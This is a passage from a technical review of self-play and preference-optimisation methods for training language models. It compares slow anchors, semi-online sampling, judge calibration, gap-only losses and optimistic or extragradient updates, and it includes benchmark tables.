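The evidence is more direct for the model that generates the training answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss and varied how often they synchronised this sampling model with the learner. They call the intermediate settings semi-online. Synchronising every s updates gives the sampling model the same mean and peak lag as a periodic copy with K = s.

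For instruction following, a reward model scored the answers, and the learner trained on the best and worst. For mathematics, an automatic checker separated correct from incorrect answers. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard.

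| Synchronisation | Mean lag | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | Grows | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 49.5 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 4.5 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | 2 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 0 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

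Offline training was clearly worse than online training on all four tests. In mathematics, sampling from a model up to 99 updates old did no measurable harm. Instruction following was more sensitive to old models, and Lanchantin and colleagues left out training with 100 updates between synchronisations because it was too unstable. They used only 1,000 prompts for this task, so 100 updates meant about three passes through the data with answers from the same old model.

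Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform similarly. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but on Arena-Hard the model synchronised every ten updates scored 7.4 points below the online model. The 95% confidence intervals for those scores do not overlap.

Tsai and colleagues compare DNO's sampling in rounds with this semi-online scheme. A round in their experiments covered about 21,000 prompts, whereas ten updates in the instruction-following experiment covered only about 310. The good results at short intervals are therefore weak evidence for such long rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares its online algorithm with other methods, including periodic RLHF, which renews the sampling model every 400 batches and retrains the policy from its starting point each time. Shorter periods bring larger gains but require more retraining. The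 online algorithm avoids this retraining by updating the reward model and the policy incrementally as new comparisons arrive.

Semi-online training saves time because a developer can generate all the answers for an interval in parallel. But the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues involve scores and correct answers, which cannot form preference cycles. They measure how much worse a model performs when it learns from outdated answers, but do not show whether a lagging opponent would destabilise a preference game.

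### Reference models that move too slowly

A slow reference model can also do harm in language-model training without an opponent. In mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues found that a fixed reference and faster training made answers more likely to become extremely short. Reward on held-out problems was lower when this happened. They suspect the answers shortened because the model's answers were already either very short or very long.

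*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares three methods with a fixed reference model and with one that is reset every 160 or 320 updates. Each run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 8,000 updates, with rewards from automatic checks. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Method | Fixed reference | Reset every 320 updates | Reset every 160 updates |
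|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| AGRO | 41.5% | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| GGPO | 33.0% | 45.0% | 46.6% |

The two methods that benefited from resets did better with the shorter period, which halves the lag. But the runs with a reset every 320 updates used a single seed, so the differences of 1.2 and 1.6 points between the two periods could be noise. GGPO's gain of more than 13 points over a fixed reference is much less likely to be noise, even though that setting also had only one seed. GRPO was almost unaffected, so the right lag depends on how a method uses its reference.

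The choice can also make very little difference. *TUR-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO, compares a fixed reference with a moving average (ρ = 0.005, a lag of 199 steps) in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The moving average raised the score from 62.4% to 62.8% on a mathematics test and from 44.7% to 45.1% on open questions. It also slightly improved how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

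### What to log during a run

In plain self-play, the win rate against the current opponent is uninformative because a policy's win rate against itself is always 50%. The divergence from the anchor is more useful, and training with a slow anchor already computes the log-probabilities needed for it. Multiplying the divergence by λ puts it on the same scale as the win rate. For example, at λ = 0.01, a divergence of 5 lowers the learner's objective as much as losing five percentage points of win rate.

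Developers who use a periodic copy should record the policy's divergence from that copy just before each reset, when it is usually highest. An average over the whole period would hide the peak. They also need to log the policy's divergence from the base reference, because resets can hide it.

Matches against saved checkpoints can reveal a cycle. In the first rock, paper, scissors example, the policy after 12 updates beats the policy after eight updates 58% of the time, and the policy after eight updates beats the policy after four updates 53% of the time, but the policy after four updates beats the policy after 12 updates 54% of the time. A log of wins against only the previous checkpoint would show steady progress. Checkpoints should also be unevenly spaced, because evenly spaced ones can fall a full cycle apart and look almost identical.

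These matches require many comparisons. If the verdicts are independent, it takes about 625 of them to put a 54% win rate two standard errors from a tie. Freezing a checkpoint and training a new opponent against it, as Savcı did, is a more direct test but takes more compute.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked answer length and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell sharply in their online and semi-online mathematics runs even when answer length was stable, so length alone is an incomplete warning sign. A sudden change in either measure may have causes other than lag, but it is a reason to check the divergence and the checkpoint matches.

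The next table lists signs that the lag is too short or too long. These signs are inferences from the linear model and the Coin Game, so they are hypotheses to test in a language-model run.

| Measurement | Too little lag | Too much lag |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the anchor | Close to zero throughout | Large for long periods, or high before every reset |
| Matches against checkpoints | Wins against recent ones, losses to some older ones | Little progress, or new losses as the learner returns towards the anchor |
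| Newly trained opponent | Its success rises and falls as training goes on | Its success rises and stays high |
| Short trial with a longer lag | Steadier training | Slower progress or a collapse |

A training program can also respond to the divergence automatically. *SIFR* (2026) describes such a method for flow models, which generate samples by gradually transforming random noise. Its anchor is a moving average over training rounds with ρ = 0.5. After each round, the program measures the learner's drift from the anchor and smooths this measurement to get D. It then updates the penalty weight by

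log λ ← log λ + a · clip(D/δ − 1, −1, 1),

where δ is a fixed budget for the drift, a sets the speed of adjustment, and the clipping limits each change. The penalty becomes stronger when the drift exceeds the budget and weaker when it falls below it.

In self-play with a very slow anchor, this rule could make matters worse. The drift would exceed the budget because the anchor is old, so the program would raise λ. That would increase the product of penalty weight and lag, which predicted collapse in the Coin Game. Updating the anchor faster would reduce both the drift and that product.

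## Other causes of instability and other remedies

The argument for slowly updated copies is that they damp cycles in training. If a single score for each answer explains the judge's verdicts, training has no cycles to damp, so any instability must have another cause.

### How cyclic preferences are

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split the log-odds that one answer beats another into a transitive part and a cyclic part. They rank answers by score, defined as an answer's average log-odds against all answers. The transitive part is the difference between the two answers' scores. The cyclic part is the remainder, which averages zero for every answer. In rock, paper, scissors, all three scores are zero, so the preference is entirely cyclic.

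They then trained three kinds of judge on the same preference data. The Bradley–Terry judge gives each answer only a score. The General Preference Model gives each answer a vector, which lets it represent cycles. The hybrid judge adds the two. The table gives their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of picking good answers from a small set. The results use the better of two vector sizes.

| Judge | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
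|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

Adding the cyclic part to the score raised accuracy by 1.7 points with the smaller model and 0.9 with the larger. These gains are weak evidence of cycles. The benchmark compares correct answers with incorrect ones, which a single score can separate, so the extra parameters may have helped in some other way. The vectors also did not average zero, as they would if the part were purely cyclic. Each vector has length one, and with the smaller model their mean was about (0.13, −0.51). If the vectors for every prompt had this mean and spread evenly around it, ranking information would account for about 43% of the mean squared log-odds from the supposedly cyclic part.

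The training results also suggest a modest role for cycles. SPPO with a Bradley–Terry judge raised Gemma-2-9B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 38.4% to 48.8%. The hybrid judge with a new training schedule reached 52.2%, so about three quarters of the total gain came without a cyclic part. The schedule also gives the cyclic part less weight than the transitive part. With the main setting, round t multiplies the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t and the transitive part by 1 + 1/√t, so the cyclic part has a weight of zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third.

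Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on cycles they built from answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, comparing each pair on a different quality. The hybrid judge learned these cycles almost perfectly. This shows that a judge can represent a cycle, but these cycles exist only because the criterion changes from pair to pair.

Another indirect sign of cyclic preferences is a test cited in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). A model that compares two answers directly judged them better than a reward model trained on the same data. Reading the answers side by side could explain that advantage even if the preferences contain no cycles.

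None of this evidence shows how often people or model judges produce cycles. Simply counting cycles would overstate the rate, because noisy verdicts form some by chance. Suppose the odds are 3 to 2 that A beats B, 3 to 2 that B beats C and 9 to 4 that A beats C. These odds are perfectly consistent with ranking A first, B second and C third, yet one verdict per pair would produce a cycle 22% of the time. A judge that chose at random would produce one 25% of the time. A useful measurement needs repeated verdicts on each pair, with the pair shown in both orders.

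### How much rotation there is to damp

The linear model shows how the cyclic part affects training. Take three answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at equilibrium. Go round the triangle, from the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third back to the first, adding up each win rate minus ½. Call the total C. The speed of rotation is then

ω = |C| · √(p₁p₂p₃).

In rock, paper, scissors, C is 1.5, which gives the earlier value of 0.289. If the chance of winning is ½ plus a difference in scores, C is exactly zero and there is no rotation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a little rotation remains. If the three scores are spaced one unit of log-odds apart, the win rates are 73%, 73% and 88%, and C is about 0.08. Rotation is then 18 times slower than in rock, paper, scissors at the same policy probabilities.

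Rotation also slows as the policy concentrates on one answer. If one answer has 98% probability and the others 1% each, rotation is 19 times slower than at equal probabilities. A cycle among answers that the equilibrium policy rarely gives therefore does almost no harm.

When there is so little rotation, a slow anchor mostly slows the learner, as it seems to have done in Animal Shogi. Neither PaLM 2's comparisons of 14 summarisation policies nor the Nash Prox test revealed a cycle, which suggests that there is little rotation in language models too. But those comparisons average over many prompts, so they could miss cycles between the answers to a single prompt.

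### A judge that is too confident

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces instability in SPPO to its judge. PairRM, the small preference model that SPPO uses, often gives a near-certain win to one of two answers that mean almost the same thing. SPPO treats the win rate as an exact target for the learner's log-probabilities, so the learner has to separate answers that hardly differ and may fit the judge's noise to do so.

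S-SPPO moves such targets towards a tie. A separate embedding model measures the similarity S of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the calibrated win rate is

P_c = ½ + (1 − S)(P − ½).

Suppose the judge gives an answer a win rate of 0.95 and the anchor weight λ is 0.1. SPPO's target is then (0.95 − 0.5)/0.1 = 4.5, which corresponds to making the answer about 90 times as likely. If S is 0.9, the calibrated win rate is 0.545 and the factor falls to about 1.6. S-SPPO also penalises the learner for representing the two answers too similarly in its final layer, because many near-ties could otherwise erase useful distinctions.

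The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Test | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| MT-Bench | S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard | SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Arena-Hard | S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | SPPO | 35.7 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | S-SPPO | 38.2 | 44.8 | 47.5 |

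SPPO lost only 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, which Chen and colleagues call a severe collapse, and its AlpacaEval score rose in every round. With Mistral-7B, SPPO improved in every round on all three tests. The SPPO results come from its original paper or released models, so the two sets of runs may differ in more than the calibration.

In an ablation on AlpacaEval 2.0, calibrating the win rates alone raised the final score from 44.8% to 46.2%. The penalty on similar representations alone raised it to 45.2%, and the two together raised it to 47.5%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the separate effects are uncertain.

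S-SPPO doesn't address cycling. Its calibration weakens the judge's preferences but never reverses them, so any cycle in those preferences remains. A more slowly updated opponent would not correct the judge, although pairs of near-identical answers might become rarer as the learner moved away from the older model.

A slow anchor would reduce the damage from each update, and random errors would partly cancel over time. It would not stop a consistent error, such as a preference for the longer of two equivalent answers, because the anchor follows the learner.

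### Losses that depend only on a gap

SPIN has no preference judge, so its instability has a different explanation. Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_k(y)), where π_k is the copy from the previous round. SPIN's loss depends only on the gap u(y) − u(y′) between a human answer y and the copy's answer y′. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACE* that if y′ is identical to y, the gap is always zero, so the loss is constant and every policy minimises it.

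This explains a lost signal better than it explains instability, because a zero gradient leaves the learner unchanged. It also applies only to identical answers, and a learner that had matched the human distribution would still usually write something different from the one human answer in the dataset. The gap averages zero over such pairs, so the loss, being convex, is lowest at the current policy. In a finite dataset, however, chance differences between the answers would dominate the gradient.

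Another weakness of a gap-only loss is that it can fall while the human answer becomes less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the human answer falls by 2 and that of the copy's answer falls by 5. The gap grows by 3, so with a scale of one, SPIN's logistic loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the human answer is now only 14% as likely as before. Wang and colleagues observed this in SPIN's first round, when the gap widened while u(y) for the human answers fell.

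Their method, SPACE, trains the learner to classify each answer separately as human or synthetic. With equal numbers of both, the loss is

−log σ(u(y)) − log σ(−u(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In the same example, this loss rises from 1.39 to 2.13, so training favours undoing the change. If the two answers are identical, the loss is lowest when u is zero, which keeps the learner at its current policy.

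T-SPIN keeps the gap but adds a second one. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, also use an answer y₀ from the initial model, and minimise

−log σ(log π(y) − log π(y′)) − b · log σ(log π(y′) − log π(y₀)),

with b = 0.1 after the first round. The second term still supplies a signal when the copy's answers have become as good as the human ones. The loss contains no reference model. This removes a mismatch in SPIN, where nearly half of the examples had a higher training reward for the human answer but a lower log-probability.

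The next table gives average scores on ten benchmarks. The two papers used partly different benchmarks, so only rows for the same starting model are comparable.

| Starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Mistral-7B | SPACE | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
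| Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | T-SPIN | 38.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | T-SPIN without y₀ | 38.6 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |

SPIN's average scores rose and fell by no more than 1.5 points between rounds, but its Mistral score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 40.3% to 34.9% in one round. SPACE improved its average in every round. In T-SPIN, the old answers added 1.7 points by the end, and nearly half of that gain came from one instruction-following test. T-SPIN also assumes, without checking, that the copy's answers are better than the initial model's. If training had made the model worse, the second term would reinforce the decline.

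Updating the reference model more slowly could not restore the lost signal, because identical answers have the same log-ratio under any reference model. A more slowly updated opponent could restore it by keeping the synthetic answers distinguishable from the human ones for longer, but the learner would then train on mistakes it no longer makes. In the SPACE experiments, extra passes over one fixed set of synthetic answers soon stopped helping and never matched a new round with fresh answers. T-SPIN avoids this problem by keeping the latest copy of the learner as an opponent and adding an older one.

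SPACE took about four hours per round on eight H100 processors. Using three times as many synthetic answers raised this to about 11 hours, and using seven times as many raised it to about 18, without improving the average after three rounds. T-SPIN saves the memory that a reference model would use, but it processes three answers per example instead of two.

### Looking ahead instead of holding back

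When preferences cycle, plain self-play drifts away from the equilibrium because each step uses the win rates at the current policy, and these have changed by the time the step is complete. Using an old copy of the policy is one remedy. Another is to estimate the win rates at the policy the learner is about to reach, and use those for the step.

Optimistic updates extrapolate. Let r_t(y) be the win rate of y against the policy at step t. ONPO (Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization), from Zhang and colleagues, amounts to

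log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η [2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y)] + c.

If an answer's win rate has just fallen from 0.60 to 0.55, the update uses 0.50. GARIP's version for matrix games contains the same correction.

Extragradient updates take a trial step, measure the win rates there, and then take the real step from the original policy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use

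log π_trial(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + c

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_trial) + c′.

The next table compares the factors by which one update multiplies a small deviation in the linear model, for rock, paper, scissors with no KL penalty.

| Step size η | Plain self-play | Optimistic | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0004 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
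| 1 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 0.90 |

With short steps, the optimistic and extragradient updates both turn the outward drift into an inward one of the same size. The optimistic update stops working at η = 2, where extrapolating from two past points is no longer accurate enough. The extragradient update works up to about η = 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues bound the exploitability of ONPO's average policy after T rounds by 2√D/T, compared with 2√D/√T for plain mirror descent, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. If the least likely answer has a starting probability of e^(−100), √D is 10. Exploitability is never above ½, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 40 for ONPO, or 1,600 for plain mirror descent. The practical algorithm returns the last policy, which this theorem does not cover.

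Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact win rates, the distance between EGPO's last policy and the regularised equilibrium shrinks in proportion to (1 − ητ)^T, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that this policy reaches an error of ε in the original game within about 1/ε updates.

Noise in the win rates doesn't change the speed of convergence, but it adds an error floor proportional to σ²/(ητ²), where σ² measures the noise. At τ = 0.01 and η = 1, bringing that floor below 0.1 would take about 25,000 independent verdicts for each answer at each step, ignoring constants and logarithms.

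ONPO needs no additional samples because it uses each round's verdicts twice, first to fit an auxiliary policy and then to fit the policy that writes the next answers. This doubles the number of fits and requires storing the auxiliary policy between rounds. EGPO needs answers and verdicts for both the current and the trial policy, as well as a saved set of parameters to return to. However, it takes single gradient steps on a form of the Online IPO loss, so it avoids the error that builds up when a method assumes each round's subproblem is fully solved but takes only a few gradient steps towards the solution.

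On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO improved on the strongest baseline by 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. These are relative gains, so a 9.9% gain on a baseline of 40% would be about four points. EGPO beat its baselines in pairwise comparisons after the same number of training epochs. Zhou and colleagues scored those comparisons with the preference function that defines the game, so they measure progress in that game, not resistance to a judge's errors.

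These guarantees again assume direct control over every answer's probability, and the evidence is less favourable when the policy is a neural network. The extragradient method finished with a worse result than Nash Prox in the synthetic game with 100 answers, and Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that looking ahead is not enough on its own.

One possible explanation is step size. The inward pull of both corrections is about η²ω²/2 per update, which is close to zero when steps are short, as they usually are with neural networks. In rock, paper, scissors at η = 0.1, the deviation takes about 1,660 updates to halve with either correction. With a slow anchor at λ = ρ = 0.1 it takes about 70, because the anchor's damping does not depend on step size. The anchor loses this advantage when steps are long. Methods that train in rounds, such as ONPO, can take long steps, so extrapolation may help them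 more than it helps methods that update the policy after every batch.

### A different pull towards the base reference

The third alternative is to strengthen or change the penalty for moving away from the base reference. SPPO has no such penalty after its first round. *RSPO* (2025) reports that SPPO's length-controlled win rate starts to fall in the third round, which it attributes to over-optimisation of the judge. Adding a penalty on the reverse KL divergence reduced the decline.

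The reverse KL divergence used so far averages over the learner's answers. Forward KL averages over the base reference's answers instead, so it mainly penalises the learner for dropping answers that the reference would give. The chi-square divergence averages the squared relative change in probability, so it penalises large increases very heavily.

Suppose the learner raises the probability of one worthless answer from one in a million to 1% and scales down all the others by the same factor. The reverse KL is then 0.08, the forward KL is 0.01 and the chi-square divergence is 100. For small changes, both KL divergences are close to half the chi-square divergence, so all three damp a small rotation in the same way once their weights are adjusted. The choice of divergence mostly affects how far the learner can exploit the judge.

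In the *RSPO* experiments, reverse KL raised the win rate most. Stronger reverse KL and chi-square penalties made answers longer, while a stronger forward KL penalty made them shorter and lowered the win rate. Mistral-7B did best with a mixture of forward and reverse KL, and Llama-8B with reverse KL alone. These penalties add little computation, but a permanent penalty changes the equilibrium.

RSPO attributes SPPO's decline to the learner moving too far from the base reference, while S-SPPO attributes it to the judge being too confident about near-ties. Both could be true, since a learner with no fixed reference has more room to fit the judge's errors. Neither explanation involves cycling, and a slow anchor would not fully address either problem.

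### Which methods have met on language models

Most available comparisons are between a method and its predecessor. S-SPPO and RSPO did better than SPPO, and SPACE and T-SPIN did better than SPIN. Among the methods with slow anchors, COMAL beat or tied with INPO, and Nash Prox beat Online IPO and Online DPO. The AlpacaEval scores are not comparable across these results because the models and judges differ.

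No one has directly compared a slow anchor with ONPO or EGPO on a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues compared Nash Prox with an extragradient method, but only in synthetic games. No one has combined a slow anchor with S-SPPO's calibration either, to see whether they correct separate problems. A fair test would give every method the same number of judged answers, because matching the number of updates would favour EGPO, which uses two batches per update.
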